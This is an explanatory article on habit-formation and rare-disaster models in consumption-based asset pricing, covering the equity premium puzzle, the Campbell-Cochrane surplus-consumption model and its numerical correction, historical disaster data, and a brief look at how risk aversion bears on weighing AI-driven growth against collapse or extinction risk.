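# Consumption habit, changing risk aversion and aversion to economic disasters

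## What are risk aversion, consumption habit and a consumption disaster?

Consumption-based asset pricing, a branch of financial economics, explains the prices of shares and bonds by what people expect to consume. Its premise is that a dollar is worth more to people in years when they have little to spend. People will therefore hold an asset that loses value in such years only if its price is low enough to give a high return on average.

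Two families of models have grown out of this. *By Force of Habit* (Campbell and Cochrane, 1999) sets out the best-known habit model, in which people judge consumption against the level they are used to and become more afraid of risk as consumption falls towards that level. In rare-disaster models, which Thomas Rietz proposed in 1988 and Robert Barro and Jessica Wachter later developed, people's attitude to risk can stay constant, but they know there is a small chance of a very large fall in consumption. Economists built both kinds of model to explain the stock market, but both also include an estimate of how much people dislike losing what they have. That estimate bears on the wider question of how large a risk of economic collapse a society should accept in return for faster growth.

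### Standard utility and one bet

A utility function assigns a number to each level of consumption, according to how much a person values it. Mehra and Prescott (1985), in *The Equity Premium*, worked with the usual form:

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ)

C is consumption per person, adjusted for inflation, and γ (gamma) is a fixed positive number. When γ = 1, the formula becomes the logarithm of C. The formula is called standard utility, or constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility. More consumption always increases utility, but each additional dollar adds less than the one before, and γ determines how quickly these gains shrink. As γ approaches zero, a person values all dollars nearly equally and cares almost only about the average outcome.

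A bet shows what a value of γ means. Mankiw and Zeldes (1991), in *The consumption of stockholders and nonstockholders*, asked what sure amount of consumption would be as good as an even chance of $50,000 or $100,000. For someone with γ = 2, that amount is $66,667, so they would give up a ninth of the bet's $75,000 average value to avoid the risk. (At γ = 2, utility is −1/C plus a constant, so the answer is the amount whose reciprocal is halfway between 1/50,000 and 1/100,000.) The other amounts below come from Mankiw and Zeldes.

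| γ | Sure amount as good as the bet |
|---|---|
| 1 | $70,711 |
| 2 | $66,667 |
| 3 | $63,246 |
| 5 | $58,566 |
| 10 | $53,991 |
| 20 | $51,858 |
| 30 | $51,209 |

The last row describes a very odd person, who would rather have $51,209 for certain than toss a coin for either $1,209 less or almost $49,000 more.

"Constant relative" means that only proportions matter. If both prizes become ten times larger, so does the sure amount. Economists like this property because people have become many times richer over the past century, while interest rates and the reward for holding shares have shown no matching trend.

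Mehra and Prescott reviewed the available estimates of real people's γ, including those from investors' portfolios, farmers' decisions and saving over the life cycle. Most lay between one and two. Mehra and Prescott conceded that any one of these studies could be challenged, and set ten as a generous upper limit. They needed a limit because, with a large enough γ, a modeller can produce almost any pair of returns on shares and safe assets by slightly changing the assumed path of consumption.

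### Marginal utility and the stochastic discount factor

Marginal utility is the extra utility from one more unit of consumption. Under standard utility it equals C^(−γ), so it rises when consumption falls. With γ = 2, a 2 percent fall in consumption raises marginal utility by about 4 percent, and halving consumption multiplies it by four.

The stochastic discount factor, M, is the growth of marginal utility between now and some later date, times a number β, usually a little below one, that stands for impatience:

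M = β × u′(C later) / u′(C now) = β × (C later / C now)^(−γ)

An asset's price today is the average of M times its payoff across all possible outcomes. M is "stochastic", or random, because nobody knows yet whether people will be rich or poor at the later date.

Suppose that consumption is equally likely to fall or rise by 10 percent next year, and that γ = 2 and β = 1. A contract that pays $100 only if consumption falls is worth about $62 today, while one that pays $100 only if consumption rises is worth about $41. Both pay $50 on average. Buyers accept an average loss on the first because it works as insurance, but they demand an average return of 21 percent on the second, which behaves like a share.

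*The Habit Habit* (Cochrane, 2016) reduces the whole subject to the question of what M is, that is, which times investors fear so much that they would give up some average return to have cash then. Under standard utility, these are times of low consumption, but that answer fails badly when economists quantify it.

### Two puzzles about shares

Mehra and Prescott found that, after inflation, American shares returned an average of 6.98 percent a year from 1889 to 1978, while short-term safe assets returned 0.80 percent. The difference, about 6.2 percentage points, is the equity premium. The estimate is imprecise even with ninety years of data (the standard error is 1.76 points), but it is far from zero. The premium has persisted since then. Dimson, Marsh and Staunton (2026), in *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026*, put the compound real return on American shares from 1900 to 2025 at 6.6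 percent a year, against 1.6 percent on long-term government bonds and 0.5 percent on short-term Treasury bills. A dollar in shares grew to about $3,300 in real terms, and a dollar in bills to $1.80. Shares outperformed bonds and bills in all 21 countries with unbroken records, so American luck cannot fully explain the premium.

Shares are risky, so they should return more than safe assets, but the size of the gap is hard to explain. Consumption per person is smooth. In Mehra and Prescott's data, it grew by an average of 1.8 percent a year with a standard deviation of 3.6 percent, and its growth moved only loosely with the stock market. Bad years for shares were therefore not usually years when people had to cut back on consumption. When Mehra and Prescott gave their model consumption growth like this, kept γ at or below ten and required a safe interest rate between zero and 4 percent, the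 largest premium they could get was 0.35 percentage points.

Mankiw and Zeldes instead took the premium as given and solved for γ. They got 26 with the long American series and 89 with post-war data, in which consumption is even smoother. The table above shows why hardly anyone believes such numbers. Under standard utility, a high γ also pushes the safe interest rate well above the observed rate, because people who expect to be richer later, and whose marginal utility falls fast as they get richer, want to borrow against their future income.

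Part of the gap may come from using consumption data that include families who own no shares. Mankiw and Zeldes found that only about a quarter of American families owned shares, and that these families' consumption was more volatile and followed the market more closely than that of other families. This narrows the gap but, by their own account, does not close it.

The other puzzle is how much share prices move. If investors discount dividends at a constant rate, a share's price is a forecast of its discounted future dividends. A good forecast must vary less than the thing it forecasts, just as a sensible weather forecaster predicts fewer extremes than occur. Shiller (1981), in *Do Stock Prices Move Too Much to be Justified by Subsequent Changes*, checked this against about a century of American prices and found them five to thirteen times too volatile. Even the Great Depression explains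 little of this excess. Dividends on the Standard and Poor's index fell substantially below their long-run trend in only four years of the 1930s, by 10 to 25 percent, which is far too little to justify the crash of 1929 to 1932. Anghel and Caraiani (2021), in *Stock Prices Still Move Too Much For Dividends But Less So*, revisited Shiller's result forty years later and found the excess smaller but still there.

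Shiller considered two ways to defend the idea that prices are rational forecasts. The rate at which investors discount the future might vary a great deal, or investors might have had reason to fear much larger events than any that occurred. He was sceptical of both, but habit models develop the first explanation and disaster models develop the second.

### Habit

Shiller treated changes in discount rates as changes in interest rates, and he calculated that real rates would have had to range from about −4 to +13.5 percent in one of his data sets, which is hard to believe. In Campbell and Cochrane's habit model, the safe rate is constant, while the extra return that people require for bearing risk varies.

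Risk aversion changes because people get used to what they consume. They adjust slowly as consumption rises, and Cochrane observes that when it then falls, a given level hurts more than it did on the way up. For example, a household's consumption might climb from 80 to 100 over ten years and then fall to 90. When the household first reached 90, that was the most it had ever consumed, but returning to 90 means giving things up. Standard utility is the same both times. A habit model replaces C in the utility function with C − X, where X is the habit, so that only consumption above the habit counts. If the habit was 75 the first time and 85 the second, the household's consumption above habit fell from 15 units to 5.

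It also has more to fear from another loss. A further fall of 3 units would take away a fifth of the 15 and three-fifths of the 5. The same bet is now much more frightening, although no parameter of the household's utility function has changed. On this account, share prices fall in recessions largely because people are less willing to bear the risk of holding shares, even when the outlook for dividends is no worse than usual.

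An external habit depends on everyone's average consumption, which no individual can change. An internal habit depends on a person's own past consumption, so spending more today raises the standard by which that person will judge tomorrow's consumption. Campbell and Cochrane chose an external habit, which simplifies the mathematics.

They cite the psychological finding that repeating a stimulus dulls the response to it, and suggest that habit can explain why people fear recessions so much even though the lost output is small compared with a few years' growth. These arguments make the model more plausible but do not test it. Cochrane also acknowledges that, although the model reproduces the equity premium with γ = 2, the people in it are still very averse to risk, because having consumption close to habit magnifies the effect of γ.

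### Recession, collapse and extinction

Shiller called his other explanation "academic" because nobody can statistically test a fear of events that did not happen. Research on rare disasters is in large part an attempt to test it using longer records and more countries. In *Disaster Risk and Its Implications for Asset Pricing*, Tsai and Wachter (2015) report that the standard deviation of US consumption growth was 1.25 percent a year in the 65 years after the Second World War, whereas consumption fell by about 25 percent in the Great Depression. Nobody could have inferred the size of the Depression from the postwar years alone. With γ = 2, a 25 percent fall in consumption raises marginal utility by 78 percent. An asset that becomes nearly worthless during such a fall therefore has to offer a high return in ordinary years, even if the fall is unlikely.

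An ordinary recession lowers consumption by perhaps a few percent, and growth usually makes up the loss within a few years. A consumption disaster is a rare fall that economists usually define as at least 10 or 15 percent. A collapse is a consumption disaster that people survive, which excludes extinction. The Great Depression was a collapse, and losing half or nine-tenths of consumption would also be one if people survived.

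A recession and a collapse are both points on the same utility curve, so γ (with habit, if there is one) is enough to compare them. Extinction is not on that curve, so including it requires a value for being alive. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) sets the utility of being dead at zero and adds a constant to the utility of the living, chosen so that a year of life in the United States is worth about six years of average consumption. This constant cancels when the same people are alive in every outcome being compared.

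In Jones's simplest model of artificial intelligence, AI raises growth to 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent chance of human extinction for each year of use. With γ = 1, the best policy is to run the AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, the best policy is to stop after four and a half years, when consumption is up by 57 percent and the total risk is 4 percent. The difference between the two policies comes entirely from a small change in γ. Jones says he made up the risk figures for illustration.

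In that model the world either survives and is richer or it ends. AI might also leave people alive and much poorer, and whether that risk is worth taking depends on how they weigh a loss against a gain. Under standard utility with γ = 1, halving consumption lowers utility by exactly as much as doubling it raises utility. With γ = 2 the loss is twice as large as the gain, and with γ = 3 it is four times as large. These ratios leave out habit, and asset prices give some reason to think they should include it. Campbell and Cochrane (1995) made this connection in *By Force of Habit*, the working paper behind the later article, writing that a model that captures the equity premium implies that fluctuations in consumption have important welfare costs. If AI brings both faster growth and a chance of collapse, how much risk of collapse is worth accepting for the growth depends on how much people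 dislike a sudden loss, and on whether the habits they have formed by then make it worse.

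## How does the surplus-consumption model make risk aversion change?

Campbell and Cochrane start from standard utility and replace consumption with consumption above habit:

u(C, X) = ((C − X)^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ)

If X is zero, utility takes its standard form. The people in the model are identical, and each takes X as given because habit is external. The rest of the model determines how much subtracting X raises risk aversion and how X moves over time.

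### Effective risk aversion

The model keeps track of habit through the surplus consumption ratio, which is the share of consumption that lies above habit:

S = (C − X) / C

A household that spends $100,000 a year and has a habit of $94,000 has an S of 0.06. S is 0 when consumption equals habit.

Suppose consumption rises by 1 percent while habit stays where it is. Consumption above habit is only a fraction S of the total, so it rises by 1/S percent. Marginal utility is (C − X)^(−γ), which falls by about γ percent for each of those percent, or γ/S percent altogether. The usual formula for the curvature of a utility function gives the same answer:

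−C × u″(C) / u′(C) = γC / (C − X) = γ/S

Under standard utility, curvature is γ at every level of consumption. With habit, curvature is called effective risk aversion and equals γ/S, which rises as consumption gets closer to habit. The household in the earlier example consumed 90 twice, with a habit of 75 on the way up and 85 on the way down. Its S was one-sixth the first time and one-eighteenth the second, so with γ = 2 its effective risk aversion rose from 12 to 36.

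### A rule for habit

A simple way to make habit move slowly is to set it equal to a fraction of last period's habit plus a small share of current consumption, roughly as Cochrane (2017) describes in *Macro-Finance*. But a sharp enough fall could then take consumption below habit, where this utility function is undefined. Andrew Abel had avoided this problem by dividing consumption by habit instead of subtracting habit from it, though that makes risk aversion constant.

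Campbell and Cochrane instead wrote a rule for s, the logarithm of S. A logarithm can fall without limit while S itself stays positive, so consumption always stays above habit. The rule is:

s next month = (1 − φ) × s̄ + φ × s + λ(s) × (Δc − g)

Here s̄ is the log of the steady-state ratio S̄, φ is the persistence of s, Δc is the month's growth in log consumption and g is average growth. If consumption grows as expected, the last term is zero and S drifts back towards S̄. If growth differs from g, S also moves by an amount that depends on the sensitivity function λ(s). Habit doesn't appear in the rule, but it can be calculated from C and S. Near the steady state, habit behaves much like the slow average above.

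Consumption growth in the model is g plus a random surprise, drawn every month from the same normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Campbell and Cochrane deliberately kept this process simple. Since the risk never changes, any change in the reward for bearing it must come from preferences.

### The sensitivity function

With habit, the stochastic discount factor becomes

M = β × [(C later / C now) × (S later / S now)]^(−γ)

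A surprise fall in consumption lowers both C and S, so each one percent fall raises marginal utility by about γ(1 + λ) percent, compared with γ percent under standard utility. The usual measure of the reward for bearing such risk is the Sharpe ratio, an asset's average return above the safe rate divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. In the model, no asset can have a Sharpe ratio above about γσ(1 + λ). If the reward for risk is to be higher in bad times, λ has to rise as S falls.

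Campbell and Cochrane did not estimate λ. They derived its form from three conditions:

- The safe interest rate is constant.
- At the steady state, habit does not respond to the current month's consumption, because people take time to get used to what others consume.
- Habit does not respond close to the steady state either, which also ensures that it never moves in the opposite direction to consumption.

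The shape of λ comes from the interest rate, for which the model gives

r = −log β + γg − γ(1 − φ)(s − s̄) − ½γ²σ²(1 + λ)²

Only the last two terms depend on s. Their sum is constant if (1 + λ)² falls in a straight line as s rises, which makes λ a square root:

λ(s) = (1/S̄) × √(1 − 2(s − s̄)) − 1

At the steady state this equals 1/S̄ − 1, which is how strongly log S responds to a small change in C when X stays put. Keeping habit still in the neighbourhood of the steady state as well then determines S̄:

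S̄ = σ × √(γ / (1 − φ))

The formula for λ reaches zero at s = s̄ + ½(1 − S̄²), where S is about 1.65 times its steady-state value. Campbell and Cochrane set λ to zero above this point, so unexpectedly high consumption growth cannot raise S further.

Cochrane calls the model "proudly reverse-engineered", and λ is the clearest example. λ is designed to keep the interest rate steady, so the model's steady interest rate is not evidence that the model is right.

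### The numbers

Campbell and Cochrane calibrated the model to American data from 1947 to 1995. Consumption per person grew by 1.89 percent a year with a standard deviation of 1.5 percent, and the safe rate averaged 0.94 percent. They set the persistence of s at 0.87 a year to match how slowly the ratio of share prices to dividends moves, and γ at 2 to match the Sharpe ratio of the stock market. The formulas give a steady-state S of 0.057 and a maximum of 0.094, so habit is about 94 percent of consumption in the steady state and about 91 percent when S is at its maximum.

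The table shows the results of the formulas for four values of S. The last column gives the percentage by which habit falls in the same month that consumption unexpectedly falls by 1 percent.

| State | S | γ/S | λ | Highest annual Sharpe ratio | Fall in habit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.094 | 21 | 0 | 0.03 | 1.0 |
| Steady state | 0.057 | 35 | 16.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Half the steady state | 0.029 | 70 | 26 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
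| A quarter of the steady state | 0.014 | 140 | 33 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

From the steady state, a surprise 1 percent fall in consumption cuts S by about 15 percent and raises effective risk aversion from 35 to 41. Booms have a much smaller effect. Effective risk aversion never falls below 21, however long a boom lasts, but it can rise without limit in a bad enough recession. S is usually somewhat above the steady state and occasionally drops far below it, so the model has deep recessions but no equally large booms.

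In the top row, effective risk aversion is still 21, but the highest Sharpe ratio is what standard utility with γ = 2 would give. This is because habit moves one for one with consumption when S is at its maximum, so a loss that everyone shares brings nobody closer to habit. γ/S measures how much a loss hurts when habit stays fixed. How far habit moves at the same moment matters a great deal when consumption collapses suddenly.

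A persistence of 0.87 means that half of any gap between s and its steady state closes in about five years, and that the last two years of consumption account for only about a quarter of habit. *Why Surplus Consumption in the Habit Model May be Less Persistent* argues from evidence on individual consumption that the last two years should contribute more than 98 percent. Habit that moves this fast can't explain the slow movement of share prices, so the paper explains it by letting expected consumption growth drift. If habit does move this fast, people get used to both booms and losses within a couple of years.

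The steady-state figure of 35 depends heavily on the choice of period. Combining the formulas above gives

γ/S̄ = √(γ(1 − φ)) / σ

so the smoother consumption is, the more risk-averse people in the model have to be. Campbell and Cochrane chose the post-war years because they are the harder target, with smooth consumption and a high reward for holding shares. In their longer record, which begins in the late nineteenth century, consumption growth has a standard deviation of 3.3 percent and the Sharpe ratio is about half as large. A γ of 0.7 is then enough. If persistence stays the same, the formula puts effective risk aversion in the steady state below 10. That is still far above the values of one or two that Mehra and Prescott found in most studies of individuals, but it is a long way from 35.

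### Borrowing and saving in bad times

Habit models tend to produce real interest rates that swing far more than those in the data. When S is low, people expect to be better off later, either because consumption will recover or because they will get used to having less. They want to borrow against that future, and if everyone tries to borrow at once, the interest rate rises sharply.

In Campbell and Cochrane's model, precautionary saving keeps the safe interest rate from rising when consumption falls toward habit. People close to their habit want to borrow, which pushes the rate up, but they also fear a further fall and want to save, which pushes it down. At the steady state, this precautionary saving lowers the annual safe rate by about 14 percentage points. If a surprise fall in consumption of only about 3 percent then halves the surplus-consumption ratio, S, the wish to borrow raises the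 rate by 19 points. The effect of precautionary saving grows from 14 points to 33, which offsets the rise and leaves the rate at 0.94 percent.

These forces are very large. Under standard utility with γ = 2, precautionary saving would lower the rate by only about 0.05 percentage points. Cochrane gives an even larger figure for habit, 48 percentage points, in an illustration with a fixed habit, an S of 0.05 and somewhat more volatile consumption. Two forces of this size are very unlikely to cancel exactly in a real economy. Cochrane describes the exact balance as a rhetorical point, to show that habit need not make interest rates unstable. A small change to λ lets the rate move with S.

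The model also avoids the problems high risk aversion causes under standard utility. Campbell and Cochrane calculate that standard utility needs a γ of at least 41 to produce a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. For anyone who prefers consumption sooner to later, that implies a safe interest rate above 90 percent a year. It also implies that a country growing one percentage point faster should have an interest rate about 41 points higher. In the habit model, growth affects the rate only through γ, which is 2, so the difference is 2 points. *Habits*, a set of Cochrane's class notes, explains that γ governs how willing people are to shift consumption over time, while γ/S governs how much they save against risk and the premium they demand for bearing it.

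### Bets on wealth

The ratio γ/S describes a gamble over this month's consumption. Most real gambles are over wealth, and the people in the model dislike those even more. Campbell and Cochrane put risk aversion over wealth at about 80 in the steady state. It is still 60 when S is at its maximum, and it reaches the hundreds when S is low. They explain the gap with a simple relation:

risk aversion over wealth = (γ/S) × (percentage change in own consumption for a 1 percent change in own wealth)

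The last factor is about two in this model. It would be one if people spent in proportion to their wealth. If one person receives a windfall, habit does not change, because it depends on everyone else's consumption. That person can therefore consume further above habit permanently and needs less of a cushion against bad times, so at first they raise their spending by a larger percentage than their wealth rose. Someone who suffers a loss immediately cuts spending by a larger percentage than their wealth fell.

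A risk aversion of 80 is very high. Someone with that level would give up nearly 0.4 percent of their wealth to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing 1 percent of it, compared with 0.01 percent for someone with a risk aversion of 2. Campbell and Cochrane reply that surveys which find low risk aversion ask about very large bets, far outside ordinary experience, and that people may not answer them sensibly. They add that nobody had yet built a model with identical, mildly risk-averse people that fits both the reward for holding shares and the smoothness of consumption, over short and long periods. This defends the model well against its rivals but does little to show that real people are this cautious.

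Having habit so close to consumption causes another problem. If everyone shared a single habit, anyone whose consumption was more than about 5 percent below average would be below habit. Campbell and Cochrane avoid this by giving each group in society its own habit, based on that group's average consumption. Rich and poor can then have the same S, and asset prices do not change.

They also checked what happens when habit is internal. This affects asset prices less than one might expect, because prices depend on the ratio of marginal utility at different dates. *Habits* considers a case in which habit is a simple weighted sum of past consumption and the interest rate is constant. Making habit internal then multiplies marginal utility by the same constant at every date, so the constant cancels in the ratio. In the full model the cancellation is only approximate. The average premium hardly changes,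 but interest rates are higher and vary over time.

According to *Habits*, however, the choice makes a huge difference to judgements about welfare. Extra consumption today is worth less if it also raises a person's future habit. But in Campbell and Cochrane's calculation, marginal utility with an internal habit is still positive at every level of S, so society gains from consuming more.

### What the model matches

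A model deserves credit only for matching facts that were not used to set its parameters. Campbell and Cochrane set theirs using the average and volatility of consumption growth, the safe rate, the Sharpe ratio and the persistence of the price-dividend ratio. The Sharpe ratio does not determine the size of the equity premium, because a ratio of 0.43 could come from a premium of 0.43 percent and a volatility of 1 percent. In 500,000 months of simulated data, the premium and the volatility both matched the real data almost exactly. So did the variability of share prices relative to dividends, which had troubled Shiller.

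Much of this close fit came from a numerical error. To solve the model, Campbell and Cochrane calculated the price-dividend ratio at 17 values of S and interpolated between them. Wachter (2005), in *Solving Models with External Habit*, solved it again with about a thousand values, many very close to zero, and checked that adding more made no difference. With the parameters unchanged, the premium fell by about two-fifths and the volatility by almost half.

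| Statistic | Used to set parameters? | Data, 1947–95 | Campbell and Cochrane | Wachter, fine grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpe ratio | Yes | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Equity premium (%) | No | 6.7 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Volatility of excess returns (%) | No | 15.7 | 15.2 | 8.2 |
| Standard deviation of log price–dividend ratio | No | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Average price–dividend ratio | No | 24.7 | 18.3 | 34.7 |

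The model can still come close to the data after the correction, but not with its original parameters. Wachter also solved a version calibrated to quarterly data from 1952 to 2004, with smoother consumption and an interest rate that varies with S. On the fine grid, this version gives a premium of 5.6 percent, against 5.2 in the data, and a volatility of 16.1 percent, against 15.9. It requires even more risk aversion, since its parameters imply a steady-state S of roughly 0.04 and so an effective risk aversion of about 50.

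Neither version of the model reproduces the negative skewness of share returns. Large falls in real share prices are bigger than large rises, which gives returns a skewness of about −0.95 in the quarterly data. In Wachter's accurate solutions, the skewness is close to zero with the old parameters and positive with the new ones, although Campbell and Cochrane had reported that their model produces such crashes.

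The model does better at explaining when returns are high. In the data, high prices relative to dividends tend to come before years of low returns, and the pattern strengthens over longer periods. In post-war America, the price-dividend ratio accounts for 18 percent of the variation in excess returns over one year and 55 percent over five. Campbell and Cochrane's simulations give 13 and 46 percent, though they ran these on the coarse grid too. The evidence is weaker in the longer record, where the ratio accounts for only 4 and 18 percent. In the model, the pattern arises because prices are low when S is low, and returns are then high on average while S recovers.

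In the model, as in the data, the premium on shares does not shrink over long periods. This result was surprising because most things that make people nervous about shares, such as recessions, pass, so an investor who can wait decades should hardly care about them. S always recovers eventually, but marginal utility depends on S^(−γ), which becomes enormous on the rare occasions when S is close to zero. A longer period is more likely to include one of those occasions, so the risk keeps growing.

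Campbell and Cochrane also fed actual consumption into the model to see what share prices it would have predicted. The predictions follow the boom of the 1920s, the rise of the 1960s and the declines of the 1970s. For the Great Depression, the model predicts a larger fall in share prices than occurred. The model fits worst in the early 1990s, when consumption grew slowly and predicted prices fell while actual prices rose.

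The 2008 financial crisis is a fairer test of the model because it came after the model was published. Cochrane plotted share prices relative to dividends alongside consumption relative to its recent average, and found that they fell together in 2008 and recovered together afterwards. This supports the general idea more than the exact model, because Cochrane used a simplified habit with an arbitrarily chosen persistence and shifted the scales to make the two lines fit as closely as possible from 1990 to 2015.

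### Cochrane's assessment in 2016

Looking back at the model in 2016, Cochrane said that it meets every requirement of a solution to the equity premium puzzle except low risk aversion, and that no other model had yet met them all.

The basic version of the model also has only one source of surprises. Bad news about consumption is also bad news about dividends and makes investors demand higher returns, so dividend news and changes in required returns always arrive together. In the data, the two are roughly uncorrelated. And because S alone describes the state of the economy, no other variable should improve a forecast of returns based on the ratio of prices to dividends. Cochrane cites a survey that lists 316 published variables said to predict differences in returns between shares. He doubts that so many are needed, but he also doubts that one is enough.

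He adds that economists have done little formal testing of habit models, and that less follow-up work appeared after 1999 than he had hoped. A strict test would reject the model because it makes the price-dividend ratio an exact function of S. It is more useful to ask which of its sensible predictions fail badly, but few people had tried to find out by 2016.

Consumption growth, the model's only source of surprises, has a standard deviation of 1.5 percent a year. A 10 percent fall in consumption within a year is therefore about eight standard deviations below average growth, and in practice never happens. Campbell and Cochrane explicitly contrast their account with Rietz's. In their model, people fear shares because shares do badly in recessions, and very large falls in consumption play no part. They also note that they left out occasional extremely bad states, a standard way to raise the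 premium, and that a less ambitious calibration could leave consumption considerably further above habit.

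## How do rare disasters explain asset prices with constant risk aversion?

Rare-disaster models include the extremely bad states that Campbell and Cochrane left out, and they do without habit, so γ alone measures risk aversion.

### Rietz's crash

In Mehra and Prescott's model, consumption grows slightly faster than average in good years and slightly slower in poor ones. Rietz (1988), in *The Equity Risk Premium*, added a third kind of year, a crash, which is very unlikely and never happens twice in a row. Growth returns to normal straight after a crash, but consumption starts from a much lower level.

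Rietz tried crashes of three sizes. If output halves, a 0.3 percent chance of a crash each year and a γ of 5.3 produce an equity premium of 6.15 percent and a safe interest rate of 0.89 percent, both close to the American averages. If consumption falls by only a quarter, the chance has to be about 1.4 percent and γ about 9. If the crash destroys some 98 percent of output, his most extreme case, a chance of one in 10,000 a year is enough, with a γ of 1.6. All three values of γ are below Mehra and Prescott's limit of ten.

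He also suggested that the premium had looked puzzling because American shareholders had earned a return for bearing the risk of a crash that had not happened.

### The disaster premium

A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Suppose that each year there is a chance p that consumption falls by a share b, and that share prices fall by the same proportion while a safe asset keeps its value. Let x be the return on shares above the safe rate in a year without a disaster. Under standard utility, a disaster multiplies marginal utility by (1 − b)^(−γ). When shares are correctly priced, borrowing at the safe rate to buy a few more of them brings no benefit on average, once each outcome counts in proportion to marginal utility:

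(1 − p) × x − p × b × (1 − b)^(−γ) = 0

The average return above the safe rate, over good and bad years together, is (1 − p) × x − p × b. Substituting from the first line gives

disaster premium = p × b × [(1 − b)^(−γ) − 1]

If disasters vary in size, the premium is p times the average of b × [(1 − b)^(−γ) − 1] across sizes. Ordinary fluctuations add γσ², where σ is the standard deviation of consumption growth in normal years. This tiny term was the entire premium in Mehra and Prescott's model.

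In an example with γ = 3, consumption has a 1 percent chance of falling by half each year. An investor with $100 in shares loses $50 in such a disaster, an average loss of 50 cents a year. But a dollar is worth eight times as much to people whose consumption has halved, so the investor wants about $4 a year in compensation. Subtracting the average loss leaves $3.50, a premium of 3.5 percentage points.

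If there is instead a 5 percent chance of losing a tenth, the average loss is still 50 cents, but marginal utility rises by only 37 percent when the loss occurs, and the premium is 0.19 points. One very large fall therefore raises the premium far more than several small ones with the same total.

As b approaches one, the premium grows without limit, so the theory can explain any return if the modeller is free to assume a severe enough disaster. Its credibility therefore depends on the evidence about how often disasters happen and how large they are.

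### The historical record

Barro (2006), in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, thought that economists had dismissed Rietz because his crashes seemed too large and too frequent, so he measured actual ones. Using Angus Maddison's GDP estimates for 35 countries, he counted every fall of at least 15 percent in GDP per person during the twentieth century, except for five that followed the end of a war and mainly reflected cuts in military spending. He found 60, which implies that each country had a 1.7 percent chance of such a fall each year. The average fall was 29 percent, and the largest, in Germany and Greece around the Second World War, was 64 percent. Most of the falls came with the two world wars and the Great Depression, though Latin America and Asia had eleven more after 1945.

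With γ = 4, these disasters give a premium of 3.6 percent on a claim to the whole economy's output. Company shares are riskier than that claim because companies have to pay lenders first. If companies have half as much debt as equity, the premium on their shares is 5.4 percent, and a premium of 7 percent requires a γ of 4.3. The required γ depends heavily on the size of the disasters. It would be 10 if every disaster were a fall of 25 percent, and 3.3 if every disaster were a fall of 50 percent.

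The risk of disaster also makes people want to save more. In Barro's calibration, this risk lowers the return on government bills from 12.7 percent to 3.5 percent, which removes most of the problem that a high γ causes for the safe rate.

GDP is a poor substitute for consumption in wartime. British GDP rose during both world wars while consumption fell sharply, since much of the output went to the military. *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870* (Barro and Ursúa, 2008) therefore assembled consumption data for 24 countries and better GDP data for 36. Some of Maddison's GDP figures were guesses. He had filled in the years of the Mexican revolution with a smooth trend, and he had assumed that Belgian GDP followed French GDP in both world wars. Barro and Ursúa left out countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, whose records have gaps during the Second World War, because the missing years almost certainly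 contain disasters.

They lowered the threshold to 10 percent and measured each fall from peak to trough, however many years it took. They found 95 falls in consumption, with an average size of 22 percent and an average length of 3.6 years. The GDP data gave 152 falls of about the same size and length. A γ of 3.5 then produces a premium of 4.9 percent before allowing for company debt, close to their target of 5 percent. At that γ, halving consumption lowers utility 5.7 times as much as doubling consumption raises it.

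The table shows Barro and Ursúa's results for consumption when they leave out the smaller falls, and then when they leave out wars. In every row γ is 3.5.

| Falls counted | Number | Chance per year (%) | Average fall (%) | Premium (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent or more | 95 | 3.6 | 22 | 4.9 |
| 15 percent or more | 59 | 2.2 | 28 | 4.7 |
| 20 percent or more | 36 | 1.3 | 35 | 4.4 |
| 30 percent or more | 20 | 0.7 | 43 | 4.1 |
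| 40 percent or more | 11 | 0.4 | 51 | 3.7 |
| 10 percent or more, outside war | 66 | 2.4 | 17 | 0.6 |

Eleven falls produce three-quarters of the premium. Excluding wars leaves hardly any premium, and γ would have to be about 9 to restore it. Share prices therefore imply a γ of 3.5 if American investors fear something like what happened to Europe and Asia in the 1940s, but much more risk aversion if they fear only another Great Depression.

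The falls are not independent of each other either. Tsai and Wachter point out that the record contains essentially three observations if one counts worldwide events. They argue that three are too few either to rule out the estimated distribution or to confirm it. In their view, whether the American economy is exposed to such disasters at all is a matter of prior belief. The quiet post-war decades do not settle the question, because a country with a 3.6 percent chance of disaster each year still has about a 9 percent chance of going 65 years without one.

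Two of the simplifying assumptions make the required γ look too low. One is that government bills are safe. They were safe in the Depression, when bills in the countries Barro examined earned 7.5 percent a year after inflation while shares lost 15 percent. But during the Second World War, shares lost 13.5 percent a year and bills lost 18 percent, mostly through inflation, so somebody who fears a war has little reason to prefer bills. Barro allowed for this by assuming that bills lose as much as consumption in 40 percent of disasters, but Barro and Ursúa did not. When Tsai and Wachter applied Barro's assumption to the consumption data, with γ = 4 and a threshold of 15 percent, the premium dropped from 7.2 to 4.4 percent, which implies a required γ slightly over 4.

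The formula also assumes that share prices fall as far as consumption does. Barro and Ursúa had share prices for 54 of their 95 consumption falls. Prices fell in 42 of these cases, and the median change across all 54 was a drop of 17 percent. With the actual price changes, the model gave an average return on shares of 2.9 percent a year, against 8.1 percent in the data. Excluding the crises in which share prices rose raised the model's figure to 7.5 percent, but the same exclusion in the GDP data gave only 3.4 percent. Because the results varied so much, they drew no firm conclusion.

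### A probability that moves

If the chance of disaster is constant, so is the ratio of share prices to dividends. The model can then explain why shares return so much, but not why their prices move so much, which is Shiller's puzzle.

Under standard utility, letting the chance of disaster vary doesn't solve the problem, because share prices rise when disaster becomes more likely. In Barro's calibration with γ = 4, raising the chance of disaster from zero to 1.7 percent a year doubles the ratio of share prices to earnings, from 9.7 to 19.6. Tsai and Wachter trace this to three effects. A greater chance of disaster increases the premium that investors demand and reduces the dividends they expect, both of which lower share prices. But it also makes people more eager to save, which lowers the safe interest rate and raises the price of anything that stores value. Under standard utility, the saving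 effect is the strongest unless dividends respond to a disaster more than γ times as much as consumption does.

Tsai and Wachter cite work by Berkman, Jacobsen and Lee, who used a database of political crises and found that world share prices fall when a crisis becomes more likely, and fall further for more severe crises.

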